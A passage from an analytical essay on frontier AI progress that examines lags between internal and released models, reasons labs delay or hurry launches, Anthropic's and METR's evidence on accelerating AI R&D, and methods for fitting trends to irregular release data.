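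Estimating a lag from such a result requires knowing when an internal model first produced it and when a public model could first have done the same with similar resources. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, comes closest to supplying both dates. OpenAI published it on 8 September. From the labels on OpenAI's loss chart, gw guesses that the solver was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose log-perplexity was about 0.76.

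GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about ten weeks after OpenAI published the solution. If gw's guess is right, OpenAI had been using that model, or a close relative, for at least those ten weeks, plus the time between finding the solution and publishing it. But OpenAI may have kept training the model before releasing it. If the released version was better than the one that solved the problem, the lag in ability was shorter than ten weeks.

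The size of the effort also complicates the comparison. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of work for one agent. A public model with the same resources might also have found a solution, so the result doesn't show how much of OpenAI's success came from a better model rather than from the computing power behind it.

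The October manuscripts are more informative than a collection of solved problems whose failures nobody has counted, because the model's success rate can be estimated. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model made progress on roughly 9% of them, although this rate covers only mathematics.

If researchers had the full list of problems, they could give each new public model the same prompts and the same limit on computing power, and record when one first matched the internal model's success rate. The time between the internal run and that date would be the lag for research mathematics. The main difficulty is that 372 of the answers are now public and may be in the training data of any model trained after 6 October. A fair test would need either models with earlier training data or new problems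 on which OpenAI had privately tested its internal model.

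## Why do labs release models when they do?

A developer with a working model can sell it to everyone, offer it to selected organisations or keep it to itself. Waiting gives the developer time to test the model and make it cheaper to run, and keeps it away from rivals and criminals. Releasing it brings in revenue and attention. These motives vary in strength from model to model, so release dates can be irregular even when research advances steadily.

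### Reasons to wait

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with an AI model and then spot-checked, testers of more recent models had much less time. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a safety lab, declined to assess that model formally because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days are appropriate for most such evaluations.

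A worrying test result can delay a model further. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a model at that level could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help. Every earlier OpenAI model had been at least one level lower. OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. "We need a little longer to do this safely," Altman wrote in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026).

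OpenAI also paused some training of its most advanced models, and its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). So the August measures probably slowed OpenAI's internal progress as well as its releases.

Governments can cause delays too. In early June 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the US government review its models before release, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials would approve each customer's access during this preview. Epoch AI dates the model to 9 July, 15 days after Altman told staff about the request.

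Cost may have helped to delay Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement of the model in a publicly accessible data store. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft described Mythos as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* (Adepu) reports that OpenAI told investors Anthropic lacked the computing power for it. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but the draft suggests cost was at least part of the problem.

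Developers also worry about *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Withholding a model from rivals prevents this. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic blocked prompts related to distillation in Claude Fable 5. The block is good evidence that Anthropic was worried, but it isn't clear that the worry also delayed the release.

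Finally, a developer can benefit from a model before releasing it. OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex to debug and evaluate the model itself, according to the news site ForkLog. A developer can keep using a model this way after release, so private use is a reason to wait only if keeping the model from rivals is worth more than the lost sales. In the Axios article on unreleased models, Mills reports that some people would keep the most advanced models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics.

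### Reasons to hurry

GPT-5.2 is the best-known case of a launch under pressure. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and postponed several projects to concentrate on ChatGPT. The Verge, citing people familiar with OpenAI's plans, reported that OpenAI would release GPT-5.2 on 9 December as its first response to Gemini 3. Relaying the report, 9to5Mac described that date as earlier than expected. OpenAI released the model on 11 December, 28 days after GPT-5.1.

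OpenAI's executives denied that the release was a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) points out that customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the code red.

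Both accounts could be true. A company can't build a model in three weeks, but it can bring forward the launch of one that is nearly ready. The testing period therefore shows that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but OpenAI may still have moved up the launch date.

Competition for business customers was another reason to hurry. Kahn writes that Claude had become especially popular with businesses and that, by some figures, Anthropic's share of that market had overtaken OpenAI's. GPT-5.2 was strong at coding and office work, and OpenAI presumably hoped it would win some of those customers back.

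The evidence on fundraising is weaker. A good launch may impress investors, but so may a model the company says is too dangerous to launch. AInauten's *‘Too powerful for the public’* summarises a report in which sceptics described Anthropic's restriction of Mythos as hype to lure investment. If they were right, fundraising would encourage labs to announce models early, but not necessarily to release them sooner.

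### Does a clear leader wait?

In a close race, a developer that waits a month may lose customers to a rival that launches first. A developer with a big lead can spend that month testing the model, or using it to help build the next one, and still launch first. If rivals gain 14 points a year, a five-point lead lasts about four months and a one-point lead lasts less than four weeks.

OpenAI held back GPT-4 for seven months. Buck and Anders think its lead has since shrunk so much that it probably can't hold back a leading model for that long any more. They expect this trend to reverse if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it solidly ahead. That company would have less reason to release its best models, so its internal models might get further and further ahead of its products.

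OpenAI's history partly supports this argument. OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months, including three and a half months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so ChatGPT's success didn't lead to an immediate release. No rival was close at the time, so the argument predicts that OpenAI could wait. By 2025 and 2026, the race was much closer, and outside testers usually had access for days or weeks before release. But GPT-4 was a larger step than most later models, and OpenAI had less experience with testing, so the release might have taken longer even with strong competition.

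The argument fits o1 less well. OpenAI kept the research behind it private for about ten months, during which Anthropic twice took the overall record. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to release a model as good as o1 in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead, so it probably didn't have one ready.

### The staged release of Mythos

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is a more recent test. By 26 March 2026, selected customers were trying the model. In early April, Anthropic published the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, and wrote that the "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic had never before published a system card without putting the model on sale, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It gave access to a group of organisations that would use the model to find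 and fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them.

Anthropic also planned a wider release. In a passage quoted by Willison, it said it would introduce and improve new safeguards on an upcoming, less risky Claude Opus model before offering models as powerful as Mythos to everyone. On 9 June, about two months after the April announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has filters that refuse dangerous requests or pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Both cost about half as much to use as Mythos Preview.

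The pause fits the idea that a leading lab can wait to release a model, but the June release has at least three plausible explanations. The safeguards may have been ready, the model may have become cheap enough to sell widely, or competition may have increased. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and it scored only 0.8 points below Fable 5 on the ECI, a gap equal to about three weeks of progress.

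Anthropic was a clear leader in June by some measures. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5 was four points ahead of the next-best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also says that Anthropic pulled clearly ahead with Mythos and Fable 5. According to the post, many people hope that a safety-focused lab will gain such a lead and use it to slow down. Anthropic delayed general access but then sold its best model with restrictions. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* discusses why the company would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and attributes the decision mainly to the need for revenue.

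### Do labs time their launches together?

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. ForkLog reports that both companies had planned to launch at the same date and time, and that Anthropic then moved its launch forward by 15 minutes. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* says OpenAI timed its announcement to coincide with Anthropic's, though it wrongly gives the day as Wednesday. The companies are unlikely to have chosen the same minute by accident, but neither report shows that either company changed its release date.

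Labs release models often enough that they could share some release dates by chance. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Epoch AI's data contain 11 release dates for OpenAI, 11 for Anthropic and eight for Google. OpenAI and Anthropic shared two of these dates, including 5 August 2025, when OpenAI released its gpt-oss models and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. If both companies had picked their dates at random from the year, the expected number of shared dates would be 0.33 (11 × 11 / 365), and the chance of two or more would be about 4%.

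But companies don't launch models on random days of the week. All 11 of OpenAI's launch dates were Tuesdays or Thursdays, and so were seven of Anthropic's. The next table shows the results when each company's weekdays stay fixed and only the week is randomised.

| Pair of companies | Shared dates | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI and Google | 0 | 0.7 |
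| Anthropic and Google | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three pairs | 2 | 1.9 |

With this correction, the chance of at least two shared dates between OpenAI and Anthropic rises to 16%, and the total for the three companies is almost exactly the number expected by chance. One year is too short to rule out deliberate timing, but the dates alone are not evidence of it.

Launches within a week of each other are even less surprising. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came out one week after Anthropic's latest model. Anthropic and Google together had 19 release dates that year, so there was about a 30% chance that at least one of them had released something in any given seven days.

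### What the timing does to the record

Bunched launches leave quiet periods between them. In the same year of data, the three companies released models on 28 days, or about one day in every 13. But from 7 August to 25 September 2025, and again from 17 December to 5 February, none of them released a model that Epoch AI scored. Random release dates would produce an average of only 0.6 gaps that long. The summer and Christmas holidays are a simpler explanation than coordination.

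Bringing a launch forward also lengthens the flat stretch after it. GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released with GPT-5.2, set a record 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, and the next record came 56 days later. If OpenAI had waited another four weeks, the gaps would have been 51 and 28 days, and the longer one would have come before the launch, with no change in anyone's research.

When two strong models come out close together, their order can affect how many records the chart shows. Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 164, came out just before GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166, so both set records. If OpenAI had gone first, Claude Fable 5.1 would not have set a record, and the record would have risen by about 3.5 points in one step instead of two. The order made no difference on 5 February, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points below the record GPT-5.2 Pro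 had set in December.

A delay affects the record only if the delayed model would have broken it. The government's request to stagger GPT-5.6's release didn't affect the record in Epoch AI's data, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the record Claude Fable 5 had set on 9 June. Astra's delay probably did. If OpenAI had released Astra with its final abilities on 7 August, the flat stretch that summer would have lasted 59 days instead of 85. Those 26 days are probably close to the most the delay could have added, since OpenAI was still testing the model then.

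### Slower releases after November 2026?

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that releases might slow down. OpenAI cited its new safety requirements, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither statement commits the company to a date or a number of releases. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

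OpenAI's pause in August shows that a leading lab will sometimes accept a delay. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says the decision hurt it competitively and argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. It therefore proposed common rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before they went beyond agreed limits. Under such rules, each company would lose less by waiting, but all of them would be more likely to pause at once, and then no rival's launch would keep the industry record rising.

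## What happens to the trend when unreleased models are added?

Developers rarely publish scores for models they are holding back, so outsiders usually can't add those models to a chart. Anthropic made two exceptions in 2026. In April it published scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, and in November it let METR publish a graph that included several internal models. Both times, Anthropic's trend line was steeper with the unreleased models than with its public models alone.

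### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

The Mythos scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's internal ones. Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with ECI scores because its models and its rivals' have few benchmarks in common.

To look for an acceleration, Anthropic takes the models that raised its own record and picks one of them as a breakpoint. It fits one straight line to the period before the breakpoint and another to the period after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one:

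slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint / slope before the breakpoint

A ratio of one means that the pace didn't change. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Two of the breakpoints gave these results:

| Breakpoint | Slope before (AECI points a year) | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
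| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The later slopes differ so much because they spread the same jump over different lengths of time. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line. That adds about 16 points a year to the slope when spread over the 134 days since Opus 4.5 came out, and about 35 when spread over the 61 days since Opus 4.6. The higher ratio also depends on a single new model, so a lucky score for Mythos Preview would inflate it badly.

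Mythos Preview's score was less certain than those of earlier models because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its biggest uncertainty, since a different but equally reasonable set could have made the model look stronger or weaker. The model looked especially strong in cybersecurity. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a separate index for that field, and its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* concludes that the model was a major advance in writing working attacks.

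### What the public models showed

On 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 and rival models from OpenAI and Google on several important benchmarks. In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic compared both new models with a trend line that rises 13.6 AECI points a year, which it had fitted to eight models up to Opus 4.6.

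| Model | Who could use it | Points above the line | Equivalent lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 5.8 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Everyone | 1.0 | 4 weeks |

One point was within the normal error, so someone who saw only public models in April would have found no break in the trend. Adding one unreleased model can also change the status of another model, as happened with Opus 4.7. It extended the public record because it was the best model Anthropic had put on general sale. But Mythos Preview had already scored higher in Anthropic's own data, so Opus 4.7 set no record there and was excluded from the slope-ratio test.

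The same thing happened in late May with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic's public record on the ECI rose by only 2.7 points in the 112 days from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, a rate of 9 points a year. Twelve days later, Claude Fable 5 raised it by another 4.8 points. The public chart therefore showed slow progress in the spring and a jump in June, even though in April Anthropic had reported a model far above its own trend.

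Mythos Preview may have been above the old trend line because it was larger, not because all of Anthropic's models were secretly improving faster. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* takes as evidence for this that Opus 4.7 fell almost exactly on the line. If so, the public models gave a fair picture of progress at the size of Opus, but didn't show that Anthropic had built something larger.

### Speeding up or catching up?

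Anthropic's test compares Mythos Preview only with earlier Claude models. To compare it with models from OpenAI and Google, the writer Ramez Naam converted the AECI scores to Epoch AI's scale, which put Mythos Preview at about 161. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this score was roughly on the industry's trend, even though on the AECI the model looked like six months of progress in two months.

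Both findings can be true, because Anthropic had been behind the industry trend. In February, Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to industry records. A score of 161 would put Mythos Preview 1.5 points above that line in April. Anthropic would then have gained 3.7 points relative to the trend in two months, and more than half of that gain would have come from catching up to it.

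Adding Mythos Preview, a restricted model, to the chart with a score of 161 would leave the long-run trend in the industry frontier almost unchanged. The record in early April was GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6, so Mythos Preview would have raised it by about 2.4 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out 16 days later and scored 161.7, so most of the rise to 161.7 would appear 16 days earlier on the chart.

The figure of 161 may be too high because Anthropic had apparently anchored its scale to the wrong model. It set the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 at 130, instead of the original from June. Epoch AI's data put the updated model at about 134.3. If GPT-5 is at 150 on both scales, the mistake stretches the 15.7-point gap between the two models to 20 points, and a score of 161 on the stretched scale corresponds to 158.6 on Epoch AI's. Todd had heard that Naam's chart corrected for only part of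 this error, and that the true figure was probably slightly below 161. With the full correction, Mythos Preview would only have tied with GPT-5.4 Pro.

Naam also reported using a Claude model to do the conversion, and the resulting chart seems to misplace Claude 3 Opus. A reader of Todd's essay raised a more basic objection, pointing out that the two charts use the same data. Todd's best guess was that the AECI contains more coding and *agentic* tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch AI's scale. But rescaling AECI scores can't show how well Mythos Preview would have done on a test with more mathematics, which could only be learned by running Epoch AI's benchmarks.

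Rescaling can't remove the break in Anthropic's own trend either. If each ECI score is a constant plus q times the AECI score, converting the scores multiplies the slopes before and after the break by q, so their ratio stays the same. Mythos Preview looks ordinary on the converted chart because it is compared with OpenAI's models, which had been ahead of Anthropic's.

### Why was Mythos ahead of Anthropic's trend?

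Todd considers four explanations:

- The score was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after falling behind.
- Anthropic increased training computation by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A jump of this kind brings future progress forward, but a developer can't keep repeating it.
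- Models were learning general skills of planning and correcting errors, which would make progress on agentic tasks speed up further.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were improving models three times as fast.

Todd finds the first two most plausible. The effect described in the fourth may be too small. Anthropic's technical staff said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that the true figure was closer to 1.6. Todd estimates that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.2, since research also needs computing power for experiments.

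Anthropic also rejected the fourth explanation. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and they said AI hadn't helped much. The timing also counts against this explanation, because any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come largely from older, weaker models. Some employees credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions in its first weeks of use, but when Anthropic checked, those contributions were smaller than they had seemed or consisted of carrying out a human's plan. Anthropic couldn't publish details of the human research, so outsiders had to take its most direct evidence on trust.

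Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big models were also above the ECI trend. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 both were, but by margins too small to tell whether an acceleration had begun. Answering that required looking at more Anthropic models, including unreleased ones.

### METR's investigation

Data on some of these models came a few months later from METR's investigation of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

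METR had benchmark scores, interviews, Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results, and data on training computation, staff numbers and use of AI. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes, so it relied heavily on data that Anthropic had collected.

METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was less certain of its overall judgement that the pace had doubled, and thought the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

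This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. News coverage could make it sound broader. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) begins by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons why the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction, which favours the lower ratio. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. That would make its progress look smaller beside theirs and favour the higher ratio.

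Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from determining which of these explanations is right. The terms of the investigation allowed METR to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing but can't check how strongly each kind supports the conclusion.

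An earlier document, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, shows how much this can matter. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the threshold was so close.

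### One jump or a lasting change of pace?

The jump at Mythos Preview could explain METR's result without any lasting acceleration. If Anthropic moved to a larger model once and then continued at its old pace, a straight line fitted to the whole year would still be steeper than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit this explanation but argues that the internal models rule it out.

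A simplified calculation shows why the later models matter. Suppose Anthropic gained 15 points a year before October 2025. The next table compares a single 5.8-point jump in April 2026 with a lasting increase to 29 points a year.

| Months after October 2025 | Gain at the old pace | Gain with one jump | Ratio to the old pace | Gain at 29 points a year | Ratio to the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
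| 6 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 11.3 | 17.1 | 1.5 | 21.8 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 15.0 | 20.8 | 1.4 | 29.0 | 1.9 |

In April the two accounts differ by only about one point, far too little to distinguish them when the scores are uncertain. By October they differ by eight points. If there had been only a single jump, the measured speedup should shrink as newer models arrive. Instead, according to Mowshowitz, the estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9 when METR added recent internal models. This is the best published evidence that the change of pace lasted.

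Some of that rise may come from comparing internal models with public ones, since two internal models on METR's graph scored up to 1.7 points higher than their public counterparts. If the older part of the graph contains only public versions, ending it with internal ones adds as much as 1.7 points to the final year's gain, which raises the ratio by about 0.1. That could explain half of the ratio's increase from 1.7 to 1.9, but little of the speedup.

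The choice of dates could have a similar effect. If the chart plots older models at their release dates and the newest ones at the dates when Anthropic first had them, only the older points include the release lag. But to make a steady 15 points a year look like 29, about 11 months of lag would have to disappear within a year. None of the known lags suggests that Anthropic was ever that far ahead of its public models.

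The LessWrong user dprkay worried that METR's trend lines encouraged one view of the data, so they redrew the graph in several ways with Claude Opus 5.5's help. One version had no trend lines, another showed only public models, and others showed only one family of models. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos as well as a change in slope, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the faster period started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research. So a jump explains part of METR's doubling, but the pace still seems to have increased.

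Without the Mythos models, the recent trend for the remaining models, mostly from the Opus family, was 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 points a year for Mythos. That can't continue for long, or Opus would overtake Mythos, the larger and more expensive family. dprkay suggests that Anthropic was using Mythos models to train Opus ones, which would let Opus catch up. If so, Anthropic's public models improved faster than its best models for a while, partly because of a gain it had already made in private.

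dprkay concluded that METR was probably right about a current speedup of about two, but that the figure was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. With so few models and such large errors, dprkay adds, the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected. METR had more evidence than the graph, however, and Mowshowitz writes that its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration.

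### How much of the speedup came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably had more influence in late 2025. Its reasons for crediting AI are redacted, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

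Cotra's essay uses a simple model to check whether AI could have had such a large effect. Progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better methods. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments, and Cotra treats the two as about equally important. Making researchers L times as fast then speeds up the discovery of methods by the square root of L. If s is the share of normal progress that comes from better methods, this gives:

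overall speedup = 1 + s × (√L − 1)

Cotra thinks methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, which puts s between two thirds and one half. The next table applies the formula to three estimates of L.

| Source of the estimate | How much faster researchers work | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, for Mythos Preview | 1.6 times | 1.1–1.2 |
| Anthropic staff, for Mythos Preview | 4 times | 1.5–1.7 |
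| Anthropic staff, for internal models in autumn 2026 | 12 times | 2.2–2.6 |

The reasoning that made AI an unlikely cause of Mythos Preview's jump also makes it a plausible cause of a doubling by autumn. Cotra adds that ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, so researchers would need to work about ten times as fast to sustain the doubling. That is close to the twelvefold speedup staff reported.

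The staff's own estimate is the weak point, since software engineers in a METR study Todd cites greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The result also depends on the assumption about computing power. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a boost roughly ten times as large as the fourfold one its staff reported. By that standard, even a twelvefold boost would be too small to double progress, so either METR's figure for AI's contribution is too high or Anthropic's researchers depend less on computing power than the company thought.

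### One doubling at each lab

Another explanation is that Anthropic was late to an improvement OpenAI had already made. A pseudonymous LessWrong user proposed this in response to METR's report, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024.

The industry's record ECI score began rising faster in 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% that October. But nostalgebraist argues that the faster ECI trend reflected OpenAI's progress rather than the whole industry's, because OpenAI sped up and then held the record for most of the next two years. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even on the ordinary ECI.

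Epoch AI's September 2026 data support this description.

| Anthropic's best public models | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | July 2023 to February 2024 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

The last figure depends heavily on Fable 5. If the period ended with Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the rate would be 16 points a year, and the increase would look modest. OpenAI's record rose by 14 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so Anthropic improved faster than OpenAI only after its late acceleration.

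An industry frontier can hide two separate accelerations of this kind. In the invented example below, lab A's pace doubles after year 1, from 7 to 14 points a year, and lab B's doubles after year 2, from 8 to 16.

| Year | Lab A | Lab B | Industry record | Rise in the industry record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 | – |
| 1 | 127 | 128 | 128 | 8 |
| 2 | 141 | 136 | 141 | 13 |
| 3 | 155 | 152 | 155 | 14 |
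| 4 | 169 | 168 | 169 | 14 |
| 5 | 183 | 184 | 184 | 15 |

The industry record has only one clear speedup, when lab A speeds up. Lab B's doubling in pace doesn't affect the record for more than two years, because lab B is still behind, and the record's pace hardly changes when lab B takes the lead. Someone who looked only at lab B in year 3 would report that the pace of progress had just doubled, even though the industry record had not sped up.

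nostalgebraist suspects that both real accelerations had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Nobody credited AI coding tools with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, since they weren't yet good enough. If Anthropic's speedup was the same thing a year later, it needn't be the start of a process in which better models keep making research faster.

METR partly agrees with this, since it also thought that factors other than AI had influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is over why the faster pace continued. METR had seen how much computing power Anthropic used for each kind of training, so it could check whether a surge in reinforcement learning accounted for the gains. A better reinforcement learning method wouldn't necessarily show up in those figures, though METR's interviews might have revealed it. On the published evidence,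 a delayed version of OpenAI's speedup explains the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, but not why the estimate kept rising a year later.

If AI coding tools are now speeding up research, OpenAI should also show a second acceleration, because it has similar tools. Its ECI scores showed none up to April 2026, but its pretraining loss began to fall much faster early that year. The industry frontier should eventually speed up too. If Anthropic keeps the lead and continues to gain more than 20 points a year, the frontier will have to rise at least that fast.

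## How should a trend be fitted to irregular releases?

A growth rate such as Anthropic's 22 points a year depends on which scores are included and how each is weighted. Most published trends are *least-squares* fits, which choose the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the data points. These fits weight every point equally, so the analyst has to decide whether to use one point per record score, per release or per day.

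### Four ways to prepare the data

In its April 2026 report on whether capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways.

The usual method, which Epoch AI and METR used in earlier work, keeps only the record-setting models. If ability rises steadily and developers release each model as soon as it is ready, every record lies on the true line. A long gap then leaves a period without data but doesn't change the line. A burst of records gives its period more weight because it adds points. Of the 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, three fall in the first 200 days and six in the last 203. The time since the latest record adds no data point, so an analyst who waited a year without a new record and then refitted the line would get the same slope.

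Epoch AI's "named releases" are the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. They include models that fell short of the record, so the series can go down as well as up, and a disappointing release can lower the slope before the next record is set. Point releases strongly affect the trend because each one counts, whether or not it is an improvement. The analyst also has to decide which variants are minor.

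A third method assigns each day the best score reached so far. A gap of 100 days adds 100 points at the same height, so long gaps count in proportion to their length, as they do in the average gap experienced. While a gap is open, each flat day adds a low point at the end of the series, which pulls the slope down. Gaps that have ended can also distort the slope if their typical length changes. If the best private model improves by 14 points a year, the record is on average 3.5 points below it with releases every six months, but only 1.2 points below with releases every two months. Switching to the faster schedule would add 2.3 points of apparent progress without any change in research.

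The last method also gives every day a value but joins successive records with straight lines. The record rose by 2.77 points between GPT-5 Pro on 7 October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, so the interpolated series rises by 0.066 points on each of those 42 days. This keeps frequent releases from looking like faster progress. But interpolation can't fill the gap after the latest record until a new record is set. It also uses later information. The value for 1 November depends on a model that came out on 18 November, so nobody could have calculated it at the time.

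| Preparation | Long gap that has ended | Burst of point releases | Gap still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters only | Adds no points | Extra weight for each new record | No effect |
| Named releases | Counts any models released during it | Extra weight for every release | New models count even if they set no record |
| Daily maximum | Every flat day counts | Brings the record closer to private ability | Lowers the end of the series each day |
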